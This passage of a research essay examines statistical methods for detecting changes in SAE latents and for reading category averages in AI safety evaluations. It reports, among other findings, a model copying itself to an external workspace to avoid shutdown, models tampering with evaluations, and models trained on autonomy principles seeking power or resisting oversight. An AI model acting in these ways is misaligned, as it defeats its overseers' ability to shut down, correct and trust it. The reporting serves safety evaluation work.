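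In the block with 30 affected latents, about 24 z-scores should exceed the one-sided 5% cutoff of 1.64, compared with 6.4 by chance, an excess of about seven standard deviations. At a cutoff of 3, the expected count is 4.9, compared with 0.17 by chance, and the excess grows to about 11 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin showed more generally that the best evidence for weak effects comes from z-scores well above the effects' average size, because as the cutoff rises, high z-scores from noise become rare faster than those from real effects. For the weakest detectable effects, the best cutoff is twice their size.

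They also proved that, with enough tests, higher criticism detects sparse effects whenever any method could. The researcher doesn't need to know how many effects there are or how large they are. In the same setting, Fisher's combination fails no matter how many tests there are. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, when used to decide whether anything differs at all, does no better than the maximum.

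Higher criticism can show that a block contains real effects without showing where they are. Arias-Castro and colleagues note that the smallest p-values in such cases mostly belong to units with no effect. An auditor who followed up the top-ranked latents in a flagged block might find that none of them had changed, even though others in the block had.

These proofs concern enormous numbers of tests, and their results can mislead when there are fewer. Donoho and Jin's formula for the maximum implies that 30 affected latents out of 32,768 become detectable at a shift of about 1.95 standard errors, but the actual power at a shift of 2 is 11%. In one of their own examples, a million tests include a thousand real effects of about 1.7 standard errors, and the expected excess at the best cutoff is 2.76 standard deviations, not far above the 2.29 typical of noise alone.

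Higher criticism also works poorly with a strict correction. The smallest p-value in a block can make the statistic very large by chance, so the threshold rises steeply as the permitted error rate falls. With 256 blocks, the statistic has to exceed about 72, but the 30 latents typically produce a value of about 11. By a rough calculation, the method detects the 30 latents 12% of the time and the lone latent 91% of the time, which are almost the same rates as for the maximum.

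Donoho and Jin recommend a version of higher criticism that considers only p-values above 1/b, which removes most of these chance extremes but also makes an isolated effect hard to detect. In a block of 128 latents, this version ignores cutoffs stricter than 0.008. At that cutoff, one latent is expected to pass by chance, and a single latent with a real effect adds only one more. Higher criticism is therefore better suited to testing once whether anything has changed across thousands of latents than to testing 256 small blocks separately.

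### Choosing a summary

No summary could be the best in every column of the table. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* traces this conclusion to a 1954 paper by Birnbaum, and *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) explains the reason. Any method that always treats smaller p-values as stronger evidence is the best possible method for some pattern of real effects. Because the total false positive rate is fixed, a method that gains power against one pattern loses some against another.

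Experienced reviewers have therefore given conflicting advice. A 2007 review in the annotated bibliography recommends adding z-scores, which is equivalent to using the block mean, as the most useful method across the widest range of conditions. Another review prefers Fisher's combination when there is no reason to expect a particular pattern. Neither method would suit a search for a single isolated latent.

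The mean is the right choice when a faint change is expected in the same direction across a whole block. Fisher's combination is a good choice if perhaps a quarter of the block changes in a known direction, and the sum of squares is a good choice if the directions are unknown or mixed. If only one latent or a handful is expected to change, it is better to test every unit separately, since testing the block's maximum has the same power but gives a less specific result.

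When the pattern of effects is unknown, running two tests sacrifices little power. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest combining the sum of squares with higher criticism to cover both dense and sparse effects, with a Bonferroni correction for using two tests. Murphy and colleagues found that SKAT-O, which combines the burden test with SKAT, had high power whether the variants' effects were in the same direction or opposite directions.

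In the latent example, the researchers could allow a 2.5% error rate for testing every latent and 2.5% for testing the block means. This would raise the thresholds to 4.81 for latents and 3.73 for block means. The chance of detecting the lone latent would fall from 91% to 88%, and the chance for the block with 30 affected latents from 96% to 94%. Testing each block's sum of squares instead of its mean would detect that block about 98% of the time, even if half of the 30 latents had fallen, but would usually miss a faint rise across a whole block.

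## Whether a model's features form blocks worth pooling

A block mean can easily detect 30 small changes if all 30 are in the same block. This often happens in the brain, because whole regions tend to respond together. No comparable measurement exists of whether a language model's latents change together.

Brain researchers can compare an anatomical region across people because its position is fixed. Neighboring voxels tend to behave alike, so position is a guide to function. Researchers can also draw an atlas from one set of scans and use it on another, so the boundaries don't depend on the data they are testing.

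The units of a language model can also have fixed positions. Fine-tuning doesn't renumber a model's neurons, and latents keep their numbers if researchers apply the same SAE before and after fine-tuning. But the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, as is the order of latents in an SAE. Shuffling a layer's neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output, so neuron 501 need not resemble neuron 502. Researchers therefore have to define blocks by the model's architecture, by how the units behave or by what they seem to represent.

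### Layers and attention heads

A layer is the easiest block to define, but it is very large. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary (an SAE's full set of latents) with 2.1 million entries. By the square-root rule, about 1,450 latents would have to change before testing the overall mean was certain to work better than testing one affected latent.

It is also unclear whether layers divide a model by function. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on gene activity and found that most features were specific to a few layers. In language models, however, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neurons with related functions could therefore be in different layers.

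Attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, are smaller blocks with fixed positions. Wang et al. and Ustaomeroglu & Qu studied latents instead, so their results don't show whether harmful training is concentrated in particular heads.

### Lobes of latents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for groups of latents that resemble the lobes of a brain. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer fired in each stretch of 256 tokens. They measured how often each pair fired together with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

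φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁n₀m₁m₀).

Here n₁₁ is the number of stretches in which both latents fired, n₀₀ the number in which neither fired, n₁₀ the number in which only the first fired, and n₀₁ the number in which only the second fired. In the denominator, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of stretches in which the first latent did and did not fire, and m₁ and m₀ are the same counts for the second.

A clustering algorithm then grouped latents with high coefficients. When the researchers asked for two groups, one was active mainly on code and math and the other on English text. When they asked for three, the English group split mainly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

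Latents in the same lobe also tended to have similar directions, meaning they add similar patterns to the model's activations. The lobes matched clusters based on direction alone better than shuffled clusters did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a latent's lobe from its direction, beating random directions by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out chance, but the match could still be loose, because with 16,000 latents even a loose relationship would be highly significant.

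Lobes are probably too broad for a safety screen. If two lobes share 16,000 latents about equally, roughly 90 latents in one lobe must change before testing the lobe's mean is certain to detect the change better than testing one affected latent. Emergent misalignment also crosses the boundary between the two lobes, because a model trained on insecure code can misbehave in ordinary English conversations.

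Grouping latents that fire together can also make a block more likely to contain latents with correlated noise. With an average noise correlation of just 0.01, the mean of 5,000 latents has a standard deviation about seven times as large as it would with independent noise.

Some later evidence points to similar groups in the gene-activity models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* reports 141 groups of features that fire together across the 18 layers of one model, covering at least 96% of the active features in each layer. High coverage alone is weak evidence, since grouping algorithms also find groups in random networks. The groups also matched known biological functions, which is more persuasive.

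*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compared geometric patterns in biological foundation models with several kinds of randomized data. The strongest patterns exceeded what each kind produced separately, but on average the most demanding kind could account for the observed signal. The clearest evidence came only from immune tissue.

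### Split features

Feature splitting is a better reason to pool. A small dictionary may have one latent for legal language, while a larger one has separate latents for contracts and court rulings. If training makes a model use more legal language in general, the larger dictionary splits the change among several latents, and each may change too little to be significant.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyze an idealized split in which one latent's activity is divided among several new latents that share its direction but fire on different inputs. If the original latent would have shifted by d standard errors, and it splits into s equal pieces with independent noise, each piece shifts by d/√s of its own standard errors. Adding the pieces restores the full shift.

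If a rise of six standard errors is split equally among nine of the 32,768 latents in the previous section's dictionary, each rises by two standard errors. The table gives the chance of detecting this change with a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level.

| What the researcher tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| The original latent, if it had not split | 91% |
| All latents separately, finding at least one of the nine | 3% |
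| Blocks of nine, one of which contains exactly these nine | 96% |
| Blocks of 128, one of which contains all nine | 2.5% |

Pooling recovers the change only if the block closely matches the split. In the last case, the 119 unaffected latents add so much noise that pooling is no better than testing every latent.

The right block is difficult to find because the pieces have the same direction but never fire on the same token. Clustering by direction would group them, while clustering by which latents fire on the same token would separate them. Clustering by which latents fire in the same 256-token stretch, as Li and colleagues do, could group them, but only if the pieces tend to appear in the same passages.

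More generally, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Comparing their effects on the model's output does not settle the matter. If the rest of the model behaves linearly, similarity in effect is

similarity in firing × similarity of the directions' effects on the output.

Two pieces of a split latent therefore score zero, even though both push the output the same way.

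Clusters based on direction can be small enough to be useful. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) grouped latents in Gemma-2-9B this way and looked for groups whose joint activity formed simple shapes, such as triangles. It selected 13 clusters of 4 to 26 latents for closer study. Only three random groups of the same sizes passed the initial screen. This suggests that many of the clusters reflect real structure, but some could have passed by chance.

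Absorption is harder to handle. A general latent for countries might stop firing on "France" because a separate France latent now represents both France and the general idea of a country. A change in how the model treats countries would then appear partly in the France latent, which a researcher might have put in a block about French culture.

Some researchers build the groups into the dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of features that vary together continuously, so that no single feature represents the whole concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses block-sparse featurizers to capture such concepts in vision models. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the example of a rabbit that occupies a few dimensions instead of one, with its ears and face in different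 places. Blocks like these would suit pooling better than lobes, provided that training changes the whole concept rather than just one part.

### Topics

Researchers can also group latents by what they appear to represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) tested five topic groups against five brain regions. Of the 25 pairings, seven were significant after false discovery rate control, and six of these were among the ten predicted from earlier neuroscience. An overlap this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. So topic groups can capture real structure, although this study compared a model with brains, not with another model.

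Choosing topics for a safety screen is hard. Most of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment were about sarcasm, fiction or narrative, so an auditor who had made blocks for crime, weapons and medical advice could easily have put them outside those blocks.

One practical advantage of topics is that researchers can use them to compare two models with different dictionaries without matching individual latents. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) did this for two models that outline tumors in brain scans, sorting each model's latents into tumor, background and boundary groups. Tumor latents made up 28.8% of one model's active latents and 2.8% of the other's.

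They report no significance test for this gap, and the dictionaries may explain part of it. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, found that common topics receive a disproportionate share of latents. In one experiment, a topic twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many latents. The size of a topic block therefore depends partly on the data used to train the dictionary, and a rare but dangerous topic may have very few latents.

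### Two dictionaries for one model

An atlas of latents also works only for the dictionary it was made from. If a second dictionary is trained on the same model and data from a different random starting point, its numbering and many of its latents will differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B.

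In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation along one direction. Each training run reconstructed this direction from a different set of latents, whose contributions in other directions canceled out. Removing one latent disrupted this cancellation and caused a lot of damage, so it appeared important, even though these latents make sense only as a group.

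In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred when the researchers trained dictionaries with the dominant direction included, compared with 73% to 99.5% when they removed it. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even after the removal. Gemma-2-2b, the model in which Li and colleagues found lobes, was not badly affected, since 87% of its top 50 features recurred with the direction included.

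Groups of latents may be more stable than single ones. Delisle and Tan describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual latents often failed to recur but that the space they covered together largely did. This supports pooling if researchers can identify the corresponding group in each dictionary.

One-to-one matching fails when a latent in one dictionary has split into several in another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, therefore also builds replacements from up to eight latents in the second dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's activity among its counterparts. In a tiny language model, they assigned almost 99% of one latent's activity to a latent in another dictionary with the same top words, "mom", "dad" and "my". That accounted for only about 55% of the second latent's activity, so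 the two were not equivalent.

Weakly active latents matched especially poorly. In six comparisons across three other small models, the least active latents made up about 10% of the total but accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. The latent behind a dangerous behavior could easily be among them if it rarely fires on ordinary text.

### Reading neurons directly

Researchers avoid the matching problem if they compare a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers had largely moved from neurons to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

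Other recent work supports using neurons as units. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) says that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

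Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

A behavior may depend on many neurons, even if each one is easy to read on its own. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Blocks of neurons with related meanings could therefore be worth testing, although the neurons' numbering doesn't help find these blocks.

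### Whether harmful changes follow blocks

Most methods for comparing models look for single units. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an SAE method that picks the latents whose firing frequency differs most between two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a shared dictionary to detect small differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In all ten test cases, it found at least one latent that affected the trained behavior. This shows that testing single latents can work. It doesn't show that the changes were isolated, because finding one such latent counted as a success regardless of how many others had changed.

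In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. They also studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some answers in several of these models. In others, the training had shifted the model's activations in a common direction. The first kind of change favors testing single neurons, while a suitable summary across neurons could detect the second.

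Latents can also matter jointly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected nine latents involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. Removing all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. However, the nine were selected for this task, so the result doesn't show that a block drawn in advance would have contained them all.

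The closest thing to a block-wise comparison of safety-relevant changes is Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each, they gave the base model instructions to show the trait or its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they calculated

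trait score = average activation · trait direction,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Each score is thus a weighted sum of several thousand activations. The weights can be positive or negative, so activations that move in opposite directions can add to the score instead of canceling out.

The researchers used four datasets to learn how the scores relate to misaligned behavior, then tested the method on three others. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, outperforming a method based on SAE features. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they were not independent tests.

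Reducing the seven scores to one lost the information that distinguished two Llama runs. The runs had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

This is good evidence for using a few well-chosen summaries, but trait directions are not blocks of latents. No published study appears to group latents in advance, summarize each group and test whether the summaries differ between two language models. The case for pooling latents therefore rests largely on an analogy with brain imaging.

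### Fixing the blocks on other data

Researchers need to choose blocks without using the differences they are about to test. Suppose that none of 32,768 latents has changed. The 128 with the highest z-scores will still average about 2.97. If a researcher makes these into a block, selection alone gives it a standardized mean of about 34, far above the threshold of 3.55.

The base model is a convenient source of separate data. Researchers can run it on general text, group its latents and fix the blocks before they look at the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues' method would work for this, since it needs only one model. Fine-tuning may change which latents fire together, which would make the blocks less useful but would not create false positives.

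If only the comparison data are available, researchers can form the blocks on half the prompts and test them on the other half. Suvorikova and colleagues took this precaution with single latents. They used half of their documents to pick the ten latents that contributed most to a difference between two topics, then measured the contributions on the other half. The ten accounted for only 17% of the difference, so most of it was spread over other latents.

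Splitting the prompts leaves less data for the test. Researchers can instead group the latents using all the activations, but without the labels that show which model produced them. A permutation test that shuffles these labels remains valid because shuffling does not change the groups. If the grouping uses the labels, researchers have to repeat it in every shuffle.

Researchers who try several groupings also have to correct for every grouping tried, as well as every block. Li and colleagues compared five measures of how often latents fire together, and any of them can produce two lobes or 200. As with different divisions of the brain, the choice of grouping can change which results are significant. The simplest protection is to choose one grouping in advance.

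## What category averages show and hide in safety evaluations

Researchers who pool latents have to define the blocks themselves, whereas a safety evaluation is already grouped. Developers sort the prompts into hazard categories and often publish one average over all of them, so each category is a unit and the whole evaluation is a block. The overall score can hide a change in one category, just as a block mean can hide a change in one latent.

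### Fifteen categories, one score

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the company's open-weight language model, Beam, on 100 conversations in each of 15 harm categories, from biological weapons to copyright. In each category, 60 conversations were single requests and 40 had about three turns. An AI judge decided whether the model had answered each request, refused it, or pivoted to help with a different goal, such as prevention. On average across the categories, Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among 13 open-weight models. It complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

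The company also publishes the rate for every category. The table uses those rates to compare the four models with the highest averages.

| Model | Average | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | Biological weapons, 83.3% | Sexual content, 96.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% | Sexual content, 71.4% | Radiological and nuclear weapons, 91.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | Self-harm, 72.3% | Hate speech, 95.0% |
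| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 80.6% | Biological weapons, 67.1% | Hate speech, 94.0% |

Beam's average is 3.3 points above Muse Glimmer's, and half of that gap comes from sexual content. Muse Glimmer has the higher rate in four categories, including biological weapons (87.4% against 83.3%) and radiological and nuclear weapons (91.5% against 87.8%). A team that cares mainly about those two categories might rank the models in the opposite order.

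The evidence for that ranking would be weak, though. Each category contains 70 to 150 harmful requests, so a rate near 88% has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. Chance could easily produce a 4-point gap between two models, but not plausibly the 25-point gap on sexual content.

The average also combines easy and hard requests. Beam refused or pivoted on 94.7% of clearly harmful requests, but on only 83.4% of harmful requests with an ambiguous or harmless-sounding purpose.

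The tests of whether Beam would evade human control show a more serious case of dilution. An AI auditor ran 20 simulated tasks in each of 16 scenarios, which Reflection AI sorted into four groups. Beam committed clear violations in 30% of the runs on unauthorized persistence, such as copying itself to avoid a shutdown, and in 10% of the runs on tampering with evaluations. It committed none in the other two groups, so the average of the four rates is 10%.

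All the persistence violations came from one of that group's three scenarios. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself to an external workspace so the copy could finish it. If the three scenarios contributed similar numbers of runs, Beam did this in roughly 90% of that scenario's runs. Only the scenario-level result shows that Beam does this almost every time the situation arises. The company disclosed the behavior and argued that Beam was trying to complete the task rather than preserve itself.

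An average can also suggest a broad difference when there is hardly any. In a small trial, 20 novices tried to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, half with help from Beam and half with help from another model, Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

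### The average that guided training

During development, Reflection AI used another average to compare versions of the model across many benchmarks. It first put each benchmark on a common scale:

normalized score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference).

The lower reference is a model Beam should at least match, and the upper reference is a stronger model that is the target. The company averaged the normalized scores within each category, such as safety or instruction following, then averaged the categories with equal weight.

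Suppose there are five categories with five benchmarks each. If a new version falls from the upper reference to the lower one on a single safety benchmark, the overall score drops by only 0.04. A gain of 0.05 in each of the other four categories would cancel the drop, so a developer choosing between versions by overall score alone would see no change.

To test whether two versions differ, the company used a paired bootstrap. This method randomly draws a new set of tasks from the original set, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and recalculates the difference between the versions. It is called paired because it keeps both versions' results on each task together. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval, and the difference counts as significant if the interval excludes zero.

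The company applied this method to category scores as well as overall scores. Its description mentions no correction for the number of categories, so each category comparison has its own 5% chance of a false positive. The intervals also leave out some kinds of uncertainty, as the company acknowledges. Retraining the same model might give different scores, and a judge that makes systematic mistakes would bias all the scores.

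It is simple to correct a bootstrap for multiple comparisons. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) made 12 comparisons in one of its analyses, so it cut off about 0.21% of the bootstrap results at each end (2.5% divided by 12) instead of 2.5%. For 15 harm categories, the cutoff would be about 0.17%.

### One bad category in twenty

In a hypothetical example, a safety team tests an old and a new model in 20 categories, with 200 prompts per category and separate prompts for each model. The old model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts in every category. The new model has the same rate in 19 categories, but a rate of 10% in the last one.

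In that category, the old model gives four unsafe answers and the new one gives 20. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 percentage points, so z is about 3.4 and p is about 0.0008, which is below the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0025 for 20 categories. An exact test, which is more reliable with such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.001, also below the cutoff.

Over the whole evaluation, the old model gives 80 unsafe answers to 4,000 prompts and the new one gives 96. This rise from 2.0% to 2.4% is not statistically significant (z is about 1.2, p = 0.22). Readers of a report with only this comparison would not learn that the new model is five times as likely to give an unsafe answer in one category.

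Even without any correction, the difference in the overall rate would be significant only if the rate in the bad category reached about 15.5%. The team could instead write more prompts, but it would need about 21,000 per model, rather than 4,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. The category test already has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference in that category with 200 prompts.

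The result reverses if the change is spread across many categories. If the rate rises from 2% to 3% in every category, the overall comparison gives a z of about 2.9, which is significant, while a typical category gives only about 0.6. Any given category would be significant after Bonferroni correction only about 1% of the time.

### Using the same prompts for both models

The example gave each model its own prompts. Developers more often give both models the same prompts, which allows a paired comparison. Prompts on which the two models behave alike say nothing about which is safer, so the test uses only those on which they differ. If the new model alone is unsafe on c prompts and the old model alone is unsafe on b, then McNemar's test gives

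z = (c − b) / √(c + b).

How much this helps depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts. The table reruns the example with shared prompts and varies the proportion of the old model's unsafe answers that the new model repeats.

| Share of the old model's failures that the new model repeats | z in the bad category | z overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Half | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Three quarters | 3.8 | 2.1 |
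| All | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Pairing helps the overall test most, because the failures that both models share in the 19 unchanged categories drop out of the comparison. If the models failed on exactly the same prompts in those categories, nothing would dilute the bad category, and the overall test would detect the change as easily as the category test. This is unlikely because models usually choose their words partly at random, so even one model tested twice would not fail on exactly the same prompts. Dilution can therefore be partly due to noise, and pairing is the easiest way to reduce that noise.

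*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons between five models on four public benchmarks. Unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as paired ones, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. Pairing could save fewer items in safety evaluations if unsafe answers are rare and mostly accidental, because the models would then seldom fail on the same prompts.

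### Related prompts

The calculations so far treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But prompt writers often produce many versions of one request, and a multi-turn conversation contains several related requests. If a model gives an unsafe answer to one version, it will probably do so for others.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. As with correlated latents in a block, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by

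1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and r is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster.

Suppose the 200 prompts in the bad category are ten versions each of 20 requests, and results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. The z-score falls from 3.4 to 2.0 and is no longer significant after the Bonferroni correction, so a team that ignored the clustering would report a finding that its data did not support.

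Clustered standard errors account for the correlation between prompts in the same cluster, as does a bootstrap that draws whole clusters instead of single prompts. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* used such a bootstrap, keeping all the test conditions for a vocabulary group together.

The choice of clusters can matter as much as the choice of test. Kotawala compared models with adjacent ranks in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. For four of the nine pairs, the benchmark had too few questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. When Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster, this was true of six pairs.

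The largest change was for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart. Clustering raised the number of questions needed to detect that gap from 432 to 13,621, mainly because the gap came from particular subjects. Other ways of forming clusters left between five and nine of the nine pairs unresolved.

Clustering by subject makes sense for someone who wants to know whether one model would also do better on other subjects. It suits a safety team less well, because the team chose its hazard categories deliberately and wants to know about those particular hazards. If a gap is concentrated in one category, the team should report it. The team should normally cluster prompts within categories, grouping those that share a template or a conversation.

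### What a correction costs in prompts

To keep 80% power after a correction, a team must increase the number of prompts by a factor of

((z_corrected + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84))²,

where 1.96 is the cutoff for a single two-sided test and z_corrected is the new one. For the 40 comparisons that Kotawala studied, the Bonferroni cutoff is 3.23, and the factor is 2.11. The same formula gives the cost for other numbers of comparisons:

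| Comparisons | Cutoff for z | Prompts needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.58 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1.9 times |
| 40 | 3.23 | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.4 times |

The number of prompts needed in each category rises slowly with the number of categories corrected for. A team that already corrects for 20 categories needs only about a quarter more prompts in each to correct for 100, plus prompts for the 80 new categories. On Kotawala's benchmarks, switching from separate prompts to shared ones typically reduced the number of prompts needed by about as much as correcting for 40 comparisons increased it.

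The correction changed few of Kotawala's verdicts. By the same 80% standard, the benchmarks were too small for 11 of the 40 pairs before the correction and for 14 after it. The verdict changed only for pairs between two and 15 points apart. With or without the correction, the benchmarks were too small for all seven closer pairs and large enough for all six pairs further apart.

### Categories in published comparisons

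Some published comparisons show how a summary can differ from its parts. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios about healthcare, language, public services and safety. In each scenario, an AI auditor talked with the model, and an AI judge rated the result from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The researchers ran every scenario ten times and converted the average rating to a score out of 100.

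The rate of critical failures is reported separately because a good average can hide them. Four conversations rated 3 have an average score of 75. Three conversations rated 4 and one rated 0 have the same average, but the one rated 0 is a critical failure, so the critical failure rate is 25%.

At the largest size, 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than Gemma overall and had fewer critical failures, 15.3% against 22.8%. The category results for the two models were:

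| Category | Borealis's score minus Gemma's | Borealis's critical failure rate minus Gemma's |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Public services | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |

In the language category, Borealis had the better average but more critical failures. Gautam and colleagues conclude that which model is safer depends on the category and the measure of risk.

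The evidence for the language exception is weak. The published differences imply that this category had eight scenarios, or 80 runs per model, so 3.8 points amounts to three extra critical failures, which chance could easily produce. Borealis also had more critical failures in this category at two of the other three sizes, but clearly fewer at the fourth. Over all four sizes, it had only two more than Gemma in 320 runs. The category table shows that Borealis's advantage does not extend to language, but not that Borealis is worse there.

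Corrections for multiple comparisons have also removed apparent findings. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) tested whether written instructions called skills help AI agents with office work. They tried three sets of skills with three agents on two benchmarks and compared each of the 18 combinations with the same agent working without skills. Five differences were significant at the 5% level. Three, all involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks, remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the published p-values would keep a fourth.

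All 18 differences between results with and without skills favor skills, which suggests a small, widespread benefit. The three comparisons for each agent and benchmark share one set of results without skills, so they are not independent, which leaves six separate combinations. If skills made no difference, all six would favor skills only about one time in 64. Tank and Nama argue that more of the 18 results would have survived if skills reliably helped, and that most of the apparent improvements are indistinguishable from noise. That is true of the improvements taken one at a time, but the separate tests could not detect a benefit this small.

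The researchers' main argument is that an average improvement shows only the difference between gains and losses. Across the 18 comparisons, skills fixed 553 failures but broke 324 tasks that the agents had completed without them. In one comparison, skills fixed 45 spreadsheet tasks and broke 41, so the success rate rose by just 1 point. However, the researchers ran each condition only once. An agent that ran twice without skills would also succeed on some tasks only the first time and on others only the second, so some of the 324 losses are probably random.

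Averaging can also cancel out changes in opposite directions. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) compares "virtuous" models, trained on principles that emphasize autonomy and self-worth, with "subordinate" models, trained on principles that emphasize obedience to humans. The virtuous models were more likely to seek power or resist oversight, while the subordinate models were more likely to help users with harmful requests, such as spreading misinformation. A single safety score that averaged the two kinds of risk could make the models look equally safe.

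Del Pinal and colleagues used two tests of behavior related to power and oversight, each with five subcategories. For the more heavily trained models, they report significant differences in almost every subcategory. A Bonferroni correction for ten subcategory comparisons would require a p-value of 0.005 or lower, which is hard to reach in one of the tests because it has only ten scenarios per subcategory. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on any single subcategory, because the pooled differences are in the same direction in both tests. A claim about one subcategory, such as resistance to being replaced, needs the correction.

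### Why developers still need the average

An average over many prompts is much more stable than a category rate. In the 20-category example, the old model's overall rate has a standard error of 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 for each category.

The average also protects against selective reporting. If two models are equally safe in 20 independent categories, there is a 64% chance that at least one category shows a significant difference at the uncorrected 5% level. A competitor or critic could publish that one and ignore the rest. Reporting the worst category can similarly overstate how unsafe a model is. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 2% in every category, the worst of 20 categories will typically show about 4% with 200 prompts each. Adding more categories would typically raise that figure, even though the model was just as safe.

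Averages make models easier to compare, but only if the test conditions stay the same. Reflection AI raised its upper reference scores as stronger models appeared, and it warns that overall scores are comparable only if they use the same references. Gautam and colleagues likewise treat an evaluation as a new measuring instrument if its scenarios, auditor or judge change.

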